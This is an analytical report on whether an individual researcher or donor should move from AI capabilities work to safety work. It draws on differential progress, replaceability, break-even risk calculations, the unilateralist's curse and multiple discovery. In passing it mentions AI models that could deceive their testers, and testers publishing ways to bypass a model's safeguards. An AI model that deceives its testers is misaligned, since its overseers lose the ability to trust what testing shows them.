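# Should individual researchers and donors shift their effort toward safety work?

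## What the question is and where it comes from

Differential progress means advancing what reduces risk faster than what raises it. People who worry about dangerous technologies, at present mostly artificial intelligence, recommend it as an alternative to slowing all technology down. They usually have governments, large funders or humanity as a whole in mind. It is less clear how one person should act on it.

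Suppose a machine-learning researcher has two job offers. One is from a frontier AI company, which builds the most capable AI models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. She would make training cheaper there so that the company could build stronger models sooner. This is capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring powerful systems sooner. The other offer is from a small nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, at about half the pay. This is safety work, whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of a technology. (A project can have both a safety purpose and a capabilities effect, which complicates the question later in this report.) The nonprofit can hire her only if a donor covers her salary, and the donor it has approached is considering giving the money to a malaria charity instead. The researcher and the donor both accept that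 the world would be safer if safety work ran ahead of capabilities work. They still have to decide whether that is a reason for her to take the nonprofit job or for him to fund it.

### A principle for "we"

The original term, differential technological development, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which surveyed the ways humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom thought that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, banning its development is probably impossible. Leaky regulation may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, a single breach could be the end of humanity. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. His strategy was to try to slow down the use of dangerous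 technologies and "accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive of bans, which he compares to the locks on a house: they are worth having even if they would not stop a determined burglar. But he too presents differential technological development as something "humanity should" do, which makes it hard for a single reader to apply. Bostrom noted this difficulty in passing when he wrote that we have the power to affect the rate of technological development, but that the extent of that power "depends on how we define 'we'".

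How much "we" can do depends on who "we" are. The world's governments can pay for vaccine research for decades and send inspectors into laboratories, while one researcher has about 80,000 working hours, if she works full time for forty years. Most of the other recommendations in Bostrom's paper also suit states, such as an international framework for sharing the cost of reducing risk, or a larger share of defence budgets for measures against epidemics. He does offer one rule of thumb to anyone acting out of concern for humankind, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. But to apply it, the researcher would need to know how her own choice changes that probability, and she can't learn that from the rule.

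Even if humanity should do more safety work, it does not follow that a particular person should do it. If a town is short of nurses, whether a good plumber with a bad back should retrain as one depends on how many other people are about to qualify, what the town would lose if he stopped plumbing, and whether he would be a useful nurse given his back.

### From technologies to careers

Ten years after Bostrom's paper, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened his idea to "differential intellectual progress", which means putting intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of intellectual progress that raises it. Bostrom's version is a special case of theirs. They argued that a good outcome from an intelligence explosion, a rapid advance of AI to far beyond human ability, depends on more than the order in which technologies arrive. People would also have to solve certain problems in decision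 theory and the theory of value before the first AI of that kind existed.

A later post for the research group Convergence Analysis proposed dropping "intellectual" too. Plain differential progress would then include changes that need no new ideas, such as the adoption of democracy in a country where everyone already knows what democracy is. The post uses this as an illustration and takes no position on whether democracy reduces risk. It also warns that differential progress is not the same as doing good. Handing out bednets may be well worth it for the infants it saves, whatever its effect on the risks humanity faces. Slowing a very slightly risky technology that would greatly help people now alive would count as differential progress but could still be a bad idea. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the donor with the malaria charity on his list should give to it.

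The wider question covers many more jobs and grants, for philosophers and treaty negotiators as well as engineers. People may also be tempted to sort whole fields into good and bad. Brian Tomasik did some of this sorting in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, first written in 2013. He guessed that advancing technology may do harm on balance, that advancing social science is probably good, and that the humanities and pure natural sciences can also help, though probably less per unit of effort.

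Tomasik advises against treating that as a ranking from which to pick a career. His claims are averages over categories that overlap heavily, and he thinks they are useful mainly for broad policy questions, such as whether to support more funding for engineering programmes. For choosing a career, he wrote, a specific analysis of the activity "will be far more helpful" than a label such as "technology" or "social science". Even in casual advice, such as whether to encourage a cousin to study physics and philosophy or electrical engineering, he would let the averages shift his advice only slightly toward physics and philosophy from whatever he would have recommended before.

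Labels also go out of date. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, on his list of technologies especially worth promoting. He wrote that it has its own dangers, but that humanity will have to face those eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help with other threats, especially nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He wonders how much such lists reflect public worry, which in 2002 was more about nanotechnology than AI. A student who had taken the 2002 list as career advice might well have ended up in what is now called capabilities work.

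### The moves open to one person

Convergence Analysis distinguishes between advancing things that reduce risk and slowing things that increase it. Its examples of slowing include removing funding, restricting knowledge and being less productive oneself. An individual has at least five options.

A person can leave risky work or decline to start it. This slows capabilities work by the difference between what she would have contributed and what her replacement contributes, and it does nothing further for safety. A researcher who quits to open a bakery has only this effect. A person can also enter safety work, and if she comes from accountancy, she adds to safety without taking anything away from capabilities. The researcher with two offers would do both by accepting the nonprofit's job, because she would be turning down the company's. The two effects need separate estimates, because one could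 well be large and the other close to nothing.

A researcher can take the less drastic step of changing projects within her job. Companies that train large models also need people to test them, and she might keep her salary and colleagues if she transferred, though her manager would have to agree. Without changing jobs, she can also leave a result unpublished, such as a training trick, but this works only until somebody else finds it.

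Finally, anyone with money can redirect it. The donor does this if he funds the tester's post instead of bednets. The researcher could do it too, by taking the company's salary and giving away a large part of it, which effective altruists call earning to give. She would then be doing capabilities work while funding safety work, and would have to weigh the effects of one against those of the other.

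Convergence Analysis tentatively prefers advancing safety to slowing danger. It argues that people generally like funding and access to knowledge, so they resist attempts to limit either, and that restrictions on research have had mixed success. It acknowledges that these claims need more evidence than its post gives. The point about resistance also seems weaker for one person than for a movement, because a researcher who quietly declines a job makes far fewer enemies than a campaign to cut a field's funding. She is more likely to worry that the company will quickly hire someone else.

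### Four terms for measuring a choice

The *marginal effect* of a choice is the difference that one more person or one more dollar makes, given what everyone else already does. *EA Concept*, a short explainer on thinking at the margin, illustrates it with water and diamonds. People die without water, so its average value is high, but in a rich country one more gallon is worth little because water is plentiful. One more diamond is worth a good deal because diamonds are scarce. Similarly, a cause can matter enormously while the next person to join it adds little, so the donor can't judge what one more tester is worth from the importance of AI safety alone.

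The *counterfactual effect* of a choice is the difference between what happens when it is made and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, gives an example in *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*. A bystander at an accident pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR himself. The patient regains consciousness but has permanent spinal damage, and the paramedics would have achieved a full recovery. The counterfactual effect of the bystander's choice is therefore the spinal damage, even though he appears to have saved a life.

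*Replacement* is the extent to which someone else does the work a person declines or leaves. The standard illustration, used in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have held her post, so she cannot claim credit for saving all 100 patients. If the other surgeon would have saved 90 of them, her counterfactual effect at that hospital is 10 lives. Her total effect also includes whatever good the other surgeon does elsewhere because the post was filled.

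The figure of 90 is invented, but people are prone to assume something like it without checking. In its early days, 80,000 Hours itself occasionally suggested that the direct impact of a job is typically near zero once one allows for replacement, and it apologised for this in the 2015 article. Sometimes an employer can't find anyone else suitable at the same salary. Even when it can, the person who gets the offer is its top candidate, and the next best may be a good deal worse. Replacement is therefore often partial, and half of a large benefit or harm is still large. So the researcher can't dismiss the good she would do at the nonprofit, or excuse the capabilities work, by saying that someone else would do it.

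Someone has a *comparative advantage* in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than someone else would, whether or not they are better at it. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage* describes two roommates preparing a dinner party. One is better at both cooking and cleaning, but she is far better at cooking and only a little better at cleaning. Every hour she spends cleaning loses the pair a lot of good cooking, so she should cook and her roommate should clean. Likewise, the researcher might be the second-best tester available and still be the right person to hire if the best one would have to abandon more valuable work.

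### Three arguments and the order of the decision

The argument from importance is that people should work on the cause they judge most important. If the researcher thinks that cause is reducing the risk from AI, she should take the safety job, and a donor who agrees should fund it.

The argument from specialisation is that a society gets more done when people divide work by comparative advantage than when everyone does a little of everything. So it is rational for some people to concentrate on safety work while others, who may hold the same views about the risk, carry on with other work.

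According to the argument from weakness, personal choices are too weak to change where technology goes. One reason is that someone else will supply whatever one person holds back. The other is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which says that unless research effectively stops, it will produce every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. *Differential technological development* quotes the conjecture from his 2014 book. If this is right, a researcher's choice matters a good deal to her own life but hardly at all to the course of AI.

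These arguments bear on different steps of one decision. The researcher and the donor first have to judge which cause matters most, and how far to act on that judgement when it might be wrong. Next they need to know whether one person can alter the path of a technology, because if nobody can, the remaining steps don't matter. If the path can be altered, they can try to estimate how much a particular move adds, given that someone else might have made it anyway, and then whether someone else is better placed to make it. They also have to check the project itself, because safety work can advance AI capabilities as a by-product, a problem called spillover. Finally, a researcher already inside an AI company has to decide whether to stay, change role or leave, while the donor has to pick a grant and estimate how much additional work the money will lead to.

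## Judging which cause matters most, and acting on that judgement

The argument from importance has three premises. First, some causes are worth far more than others, so the choice matters a good deal. Second, nobody has the time or money to take on all of them. Third, people work best on what convinces them, so a person's own judgement is a sensible guide to where she will get the most done. If all three hold, researchers and donors should each work out which cause matters most and put their effort there.

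The first premise is the boldest. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, one participant argued that the value of extra work on an issue is proportional to the issue's importance and neglectedness. The world already spends more than $1 trillion a year on research and development, and most governments try hard to raise economic growth. The participant therefore thought work on changing humanity's long-run course could be several orders of magnitude more effective than adding to those efforts.

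Factors of this size arise easily. Suppose progress on a problem depends on the percentage by which its funding grows. A million dollars adds 0.0001% to a trillion-dollar effort, but it adds 1% to a field that spends $100 million (an invented figure). If the two problems are equally important, the million does 10,000 times as much good in the small field. But this calculation leaves out how hard each problem is. A field may be small because nobody knows what to do with more money, and then the extra 1% achieves very little.

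The second premise is fairly safe. The donor could split his gift, but he can give each dollar only once, and the researcher can't take both jobs. The third premise is weaker than it looks. Conviction helps with work that takes years, but it isn't evidence that the work is worth doing. Someone with a rare skill may also achieve more in the cause she ranks second.

Researchers and donors also have to rank the causes correctly, and here the ranking depends largely on whether the direction of progress matters more than its speed. If speed matters more, making AI cheaper to train might be the better job, because powerful AI could bring cures and wealth sooner. The malaria charity would look better too, since healthier people in poor countries add to general development.

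### Speed or direction

GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, made a case for faster development in 2013. *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* starts with dangers that nobody creates, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. A richer world with better technology can cope with these more easily. GiveWell thought faster development was probably still safer even when development itself creates the danger. It lets someone design a synthetic pandemic sooner, but it also provides the medicine and money for dealing with one sooner, so the world spends less time exposed to the danger without a remedy. GiveWell also expected many of the worst risks to be ones that nobody had yet imagined, and general wealth and competence are about the only ways to prepare for those.

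In 2013 GiveWell allowed an exception for cases where people have identified a risk before the technology exists and have a promising plan for averting it. Slower development could then be safer while they carry out the plan. GiveWell knew of no compelling example at the time. Many safety researchers would now offer AI as one, although they disagree about whether anyone has a promising plan.

Those who disagree accept that progress has made life much better, but deny that this tells us much about the far future. Better technology improves life at the time and helps people invent still better technology soon afterwards, which explains why progress and welfare have risen together. This process can't go on indefinitely. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about 400 million times larger in a thousand years. In ten thousand years it grows by a factor of about 10^86, more than the number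 of atoms in the observable universe. So growth has to slow to almost nothing at some point, and people who live after that point will be about equally rich whether it came early or late. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant to live through, but afterwards the same events would have followed a hundred years early.

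A disaster from which humanity never recovers could matter to those later people. Natural disasters on that scale are rare, and most of the remaining danger comes from things people make. Faster progress brings these dangers sooner, but it also speeds up the means of dealing with them at almost the same rate. On this view, differential progress matters far more than progress in general. The argument needs the moral premise that people in the far future matter nearly as much as people alive now. By the same reasoning, someone who cares only about the next century, or perhaps even the next five centuries, should put general progress first.

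The two sides disagree mainly about whether risk builds up with calendar time or with inventions. The risk from asteroids builds up with calendar time, so getting richer sooner helps. Suppose natural disasters have a 0.01% chance each year of ending civilisation, which is probably too high. Reaching safety one year earlier would remove only that year's 0.01 percentage points of risk, even though the total over a thousand years is nearly 10%. Someone who could cut the danger from AI by 0.1 percentage points would reduce risk ten times as much.

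A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still prefer speed, because people know how to produce it by paying for laboratories and training more scientists. It is much less clear that anyone knows how to steer technology, or would choose the right direction if they could. When X-rays were new, people worried that men would use them to see through women's clothes, and nobody worried about burns or cancer.

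This is a serious objection to vague plans for steering civilisation, but a weaker one to a precaution against a particular danger. By the sceptic's own accounting, cutting the risk from natural disasters by 1% for a year is worth about as much as making the whole world progress 1% faster for that year, and it would almost certainly cost far less. The tester's job is a precaution of this kind, though whether her tests would cut the risk from AI at all is a separate question.

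Members of progress studies, the loose movement to which Crawford belongs, raise a different objection. They worry that science and growth are slowing down, and some count stagnation as a catastrophic risk in itself. They point out that every path carries some risk, so anyone who wants to slow technology should be able to estimate how much risk this would remove, what people would give up, and how likely it is to increase risk instead. They also think progress produces safety when people aim for it. On this view, most risky technologies are valuable, so people should want to have them safely rather than go without.

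That position is closer to differential progress than it looks. It opposes slowing everything down, but someone who holds it could happily take the nonprofit's job, since testing models is one way to have AI safely. The position matters more for the researcher's other offer, because declining capabilities work for the sake of safety makes sense only if faster AI is worse on balance.

### A break-even calculation from 2015

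Nick Beckstead's *Differential technological development*, a 2015 blog post for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, quantified that last point. If advanced AI arrives sooner, people have less time to make it safe. But safe advanced AI could protect humanity against other dangers, as Bostrom suggested in 2002, so if it arrives sooner, people spend fewer years exposed to them.

Beckstead took his inputs from a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 percentage points of that coming from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safe advanced AI would make other risks negligible from the time it arrived. If AI arrives one year sooner, other risk therefore falls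 by about 0.16 points. Total risk stays the same if AI risk rises by the same amount, which is 3.29% of its original 5 points.

The general formula is:

**break-even rise in AI risk per year of speed-up = (other risk ÷ AI risk) ÷ years left to 2100**

With the 2008 figures, this is (14 ÷ 5) ÷ 85, or 3.29%. Hurrying makes extinction more likely if AI risk rises by more than that for each year of speed-up, and less likely if it rises by less.

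Beckstead leaves readers to estimate how much AI risk would rise, because he couldn't think of a simple and reasonable way to model it. In his example, 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year of research would then add an average of 0.125 percentage points to the risk, or 2.5% of the original AI risk. This is below the break-even point, so faster AI would make humanity slightly safer. If ten years of research were enough to halve the risk, each lost year would add 0.25 percentage points, and faster AI would make humanity less safe. The answer changes when halving the risk takes about 15 years.

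Beckstead noticed that this was hard to reconcile with the common view that speeding up AI raises the risk of extinction. He thought the net effect was unclear, because small changes to numbers that nobody could estimate well could reverse it, so he didn't conclude that people should speed AI up.

### The same calculation in 2026

The 2008 estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Running the formula from 2026 means dividing by 74 years instead of 85 and using newer risk estimates.

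*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how much AI risk a society should accept, includes two sets of risk estimates. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with about 3 percentage points from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate was about one in six, or 16.7%, with about 10 points from AI. Ord's total is more than three times that of Metaculus, but both include about two points of other risk for every three of AI risk. The formula uses only that ratio, so both sets give a break-even rise of 0.90%.

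*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a third set of estimates, made by a panel of AI experts between May and June 2026. They cover catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, so they are not directly comparable with estimates of extinction. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly.

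The last column of the table uses Beckstead's example, in which 20 years of research would halve AI risk, so each lost year adds 2.5% to it.

| Source of the estimates | AI's share of total risk | Break-even rise per year | Effect of faster AI on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference, from 2015 (Beckstead) | 26% | 3.29% | Lowers it |
| Metaculus, from 2026 (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | 60% | 0.90% | Raises it |
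| Ord, from 2026 (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | 60% | 0.90% | Raises it |
| Experts, rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 67% | 0.68% | Raises it |
| Experts, slow AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 30% | 3.15% | Lowers it |

The answer reverses because people now attribute a much larger share of the danger to AI, not because time has passed. Putting the 2008 estimates into the formula with 74 years left would raise the break-even point to 3.78%. On the Metaculus and Ord figures, faster AI is safer only if safety research would take more than 55 years to halve the risk.

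The change was already under way in 2022, when forecasters took part in a long tournament on existential risks. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on shorter-range questions) put it at 1%. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives AI's part as 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. With 78 years then left, the break-even rises were about 1.3% for the experts and 2.1% for the superforecasters. Both are below the 2.5% in Beckstead's example, though the superforecasters' figure is close to it.

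The 2026 panel also provides some evidence on the number that Beckstead left open. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a rise of 8 points. The same experts put catastrophe from all causes at 15% in the rapid case, which leaves about 5 points for everything other than AI. On these figures, rapid AI would add more risk than it removed even if it eliminated every other danger. The experts don't seem to expect it to do that. In the slow case, AI's 2% makes up 30% of the total risk, which implies a little under 5 points of other risk, about the same as in the rapid case. This is only a rough check, because medians don't combine exactly. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of speed. AI in the slow scenario is only a capable assistant by 2030, and some of the risk that slow progress appears to avoid may only be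 postponed beyond 2100.

Beckstead himself listed many limitations of the model. Other risks won't be spread evenly over the century. If AI is due in 2050 and some dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2049 does nothing about the nanotechnology, because AI was going to arrive first anyway. AI might greatly reduce the threat from biological weapons but do much less about nuclear ones. Safety research might become more productive as AI gets closer, or it might reach diminishing returns so early that losing a year makes almost no difference. The model also leaves out disasters short of extinction and the question of which country or organisation gets advanced AI first. He had little confidence in the 2008 estimates and guessed that the survey's respondents were unusually worried to begin with.

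The choice of what to count matters at least as much as the inputs. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are already alive. He assumes they would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then raises life expectancy for any risk of universal death below about 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40. When he allows safety to improve with waiting, the best delay is usually still a few years at most.

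A cruder calculation shows the difference. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would end those deaths at once, a year's delay has to cut the risk of killing all 8 billion of us by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost by waiting. On Ord's figures and Beckstead's accounting, it has to cut the risk by only 0.09 points. Research that halved a 10% risk over 20 years would cut it by an average of 0.25 points a year, which is more than the 0.09 points needed on Beckstead's accounting but well short of 0.8.

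In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65, so not everyone whose life is at stake wants the gamble. But Bostrom's calculation explains how two people can agree about every probability and still disagree about how fast to proceed.

For the researcher, the case for safety work is much stronger than the case against speed. In every row of the table, work that lowers AI risk without affecting when AI arrives lowers total risk. The company's faster training may also count as a harm, depending on the row and on how much weight she gives to people who don't exist yet. On most recent estimates, it is a harm if she gives them a lot of weight.

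### When the most optimistic person decides

However carefully she reasons, her ranking is only one estimate, and other people have made their own. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe how acting on one's own estimate tends to go wrong when any one of several people could do something alone, even if they are all well informed and want the best for everyone. The person who acts is the one with the highest opinion of the act, and the highest opinion in a group is usually too high. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

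Suppose five research teams have separately discovered the same training trick. Publishing it would help useful applications but also help people build dangerous systems, and would do harm on balance. Each team estimates the value of publishing, with errors as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is −1, where 1 is the typical size (the standard deviation) of an error, a team will wrongly think publication worthwhile when its error is above +1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that all five teams get it right is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%. So there is a 58% chance that at least one team publishes, although each team has only a 16% chance of making the mistake.

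Suppose an act has true value *V*, *N* people could take it, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that a person's error in estimating *V* is below *x*. The probability that at least one of them acts is then 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. For the same harmful act, this probability is about 50% with four teams and 82% with ten.

A team that knows about the curse can correct for it without talking to the others. It should ask how good publication would be if its own estimate were the highest of all, because its decision only matters in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acting when the true values of possible acts vary around zero about as much as the errors do. Each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four. In the example, four teams that followed this rule would publish the harmful trick about 9% of the time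 instead of 50%.

Few people can make such calculations for real decisions, so the paper also offers simpler rules. People can share their evidence and reasoning first, unless sharing it is itself the danger. They can follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote among those able to act. Failing that, each can imagine such a vote and act only if they think it would pass. People who follow these rules defer in what they do but can still disagree. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together, and the pause lasted until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

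Deference makes most sense when an act is hard to undo and others who could have done it have chosen not to. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but their restraint made no difference once he had acted. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Publishing a dangerous result is similar, because a researcher can't recall it after her colleagues explain what she missed.

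Taking a job at a safety nonprofit is different because the researcher adds one person's work to a field and doesn't decide its size by herself. If a thousand researchers each choose between safety and capabilities, the balance between them reflects all thousand judgements, and the errors partly cancel out. If she has overrated safety work, the main loss is a few years of her effort on something less useful, and she can leave. The curse also applies when any one party can block an action, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. But a researcher who turns down a job at an AI company can rarely block the company's work by doing so.

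The curse does apply to some safety work. A tester might want to publish a method for bypassing a model's safeguards, to prove that they are weak. A donor might be the only one of six willing to fund a project that could provoke a damaging political backlash. If the worst outcome is a wasted grant, he has less reason to worry about the other five donors' refusals, though they are still evidence that he has overrated the project.

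*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the whole idea. It argues that individuals acting against the consensus have done far more good than harm, citing Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among others, and that people already have plenty of reasons to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this when they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most people with access to those papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. The second reply seems right for Ellsberg, but it weakens the rule, because someone who wants to act can usually think of a group that would approve.

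A commenter on the objection makes a point that matters more for AI, which is that the mathematics assumes everyone is honestly estimating the common good. Most of the people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had been involved in what the papers revealed, so their reluctance was poor evidence that leaking was wrong. Researchers at an AI company might similarly have personal reasons for thinking its work is safe.

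### Believing what is convenient

In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about the danger of losing control of advanced AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that he understood the argument intellectually but went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries off, and that society would enjoy large benefits well before then. He was glad that some people studied safety and was content to leave it to them.

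ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind over the winter after its release. At first he looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He revised his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Accepting the implications was painful, he wrote, because people want to see themselves as good, and a favourable picture of themselves gives them the energy to work. In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he said more bluntly that he had fallen into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved.

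If Bengio is right, the work people already do partly determines what convinces them. This is a problem for the premise that people work best on what convinces them. A capabilities researcher may find the case for capabilities work convincing partly because it is already her job.

Bengio's account relies on his own memory, and people who change their minds often come to see their old opinions as a failing. Some of his earlier beliefs were reasonable when he held them, since the systems in his laboratory were far less capable than people. He also warned that both sides of the debate have biases, and included himself. The researcher has a motive on each side, because the company would pay her twice as much and the nonprofit would let her think of herself as someone who helps prevent a disaster.

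Surveys aren't a neutral guide either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause. Commenters on the second survey noted that people who think the risk is small seldom become safety leaders. AI research probably selects for people who think it is small. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. They may be complacent because they haven't read the arguments,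 or they may not have bothered to read them because they weren't worried.

The remedies for the unilateralist's curse don't deal with this very well. Averaging many opinions removes errors that point in different directions but not errors that everyone shares, so Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. Colleagues at an AI company have the same employer and often the same friends, as do colleagues at a safety nonprofit. A vote in either office could make people more confident in a bias they share. The researcher would learn more from people who gain nothing from her choice, and from asking herself whether she would still find the company's work safe if the two salaries were reversed.

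The researcher can act on her ranking without being sure of it. Bengio recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, when Fermi put the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play this down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's caution suits a scientist deciding what to assert, but Szilard's is better for deciding what to prepare for. The researcher could doubt that AI is the greatest danger humanity faces and still reasonably take the tester's job, if her work there has some chance of changing what happens.

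## Whether one person can alter the path of a technology

The researcher's job offer from the AI company illustrates the argument from weakness most clearly. Cheaper training is possible and worth a great deal of money, so someone will work out how to do it whatever she decides. Several people are probably close to the same techniques already, because they read the same papers and face the same pressure to cut computing bills. If she declines, the company will offer the post to the next applicant. Even if it can't fill the post, its competitors will carry on at full speed and sell the cheaper models instead.

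The case that one person can't alter a technology's path rests on four claims: feasible technologies get built anyway, several people tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, employers refill vacant posts, and rivals in a race don't slow down when one competitor stops. The claims are stronger together because each fills gaps in the others. If a company struggles to replace an unusual researcher who declines a job, a rival will build the technology first. If no rival has thought of her idea yet, one will in a few years. Her refusal would make a lasting difference only if she were hard to replace, the company were hard to overtake, and nobody else were about to find what she would have worked on.

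The argument even gives her a reason to accept. If the work will happen regardless, she may as well have the salary, and she could give half of it to the nonprofit.

### The destination and the timing

The claim that feasible technologies get built anyway is close to Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. An encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technological completion conjecture*, traces it to a chapter he published in 2009. The entry's version covers every capability that the laws of physics allow, whereas Bostrom's 2014 version covers only important basic capabilities. Generating electricity from uranium is a basic capability, so the conjecture implies that someone will acquire it, but not which kind of reactor they will use, who will build it or in which century.

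In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, which *Differential technological development* quotes at length, Bostrom uses this gap to answer people who think steering research is futile. Even if a technology is certain to arrive, its effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funding can change all of these. For example, the conjecture is equally consistent with a method for detecting deception in AI models arriving two years before the first model that can deceive its testers or two years after, but the method is far more useful if it arrives before.

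He also noticed that people use the futility argument selectively. When a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field, scientists reply that researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway, but hardly anyone makes that argument against a proposal to increase funding. If extra money speeds a field up, taking money away should slow it down.

The same test applies to the job offer. The company offers the researcher twice the nonprofit's pay because it expects her to get results sooner. She could do that without affecting the world's progress, and the company would still gain from being a few months ahead of its rivals. Bostrom makes a similar allowance for countries. He supposes that a technology brings a small benefit to whoever develops it and a larger total harm to everybody. If the harm is coming anyway, even a fairly altruistic scientist might develop the technology to get the benefit.

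This reasoning needs near-certainty that the harm is coming anyway. If the probability that someone else would build the technology is *q*, then building it adds an expected harm of (1 − *q*) × *H*. It does good on balance only if

***q* > 1 − *B*/*H***

People who say that somebody else will build the technology seldom give a figure for *q*, the probability that they are right. When the harm is a hundred times the benefit, *q* has to be above 99% for the scientist's work to do more good than harm in expectation. At 95%, she adds an expected harm five times the benefit. Even if someone else is certain to build it, she may make the harm happen sooner, which the formula leaves out.

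History also offers exceptions to the rule that profitable technologies get built. Nielsen thinks public opposition stopped or greatly delayed some nuclear technologies, mostly by making them so expensive to develop that nobody explored them properly. He argues that public feeling can change a technology's commercial potential, in answer to the objection that these technologies had none. A feasible technology can also stay in very few hands for a long time. The Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and people in the industry told Nielsen that its lead is surprisingly hard to copy. He thinks copying it might take well over a decade.

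These cases weaken the claim that technology can't be steered, but movements and governments steered it, and no single protester made nuclear power expensive. The cases are therefore better evidence for policy work, which tries to change the conditions under which everyone else develops a technology, than for quietly declining a job.

### How often two people find the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had claimed the steamboat, and at least six had claimed the idea of running a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway had not become inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According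 to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any single inventor once its preconditions are in place.

The sociologist Robert Merton took this further in 1961, arguing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and that the ones made only once need a special explanation. He had collected some 260 examples of multiples, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other people made the same discoveries without knowing of his. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley makes an equally strong claim about technology, that two or more independent teams invent almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time.

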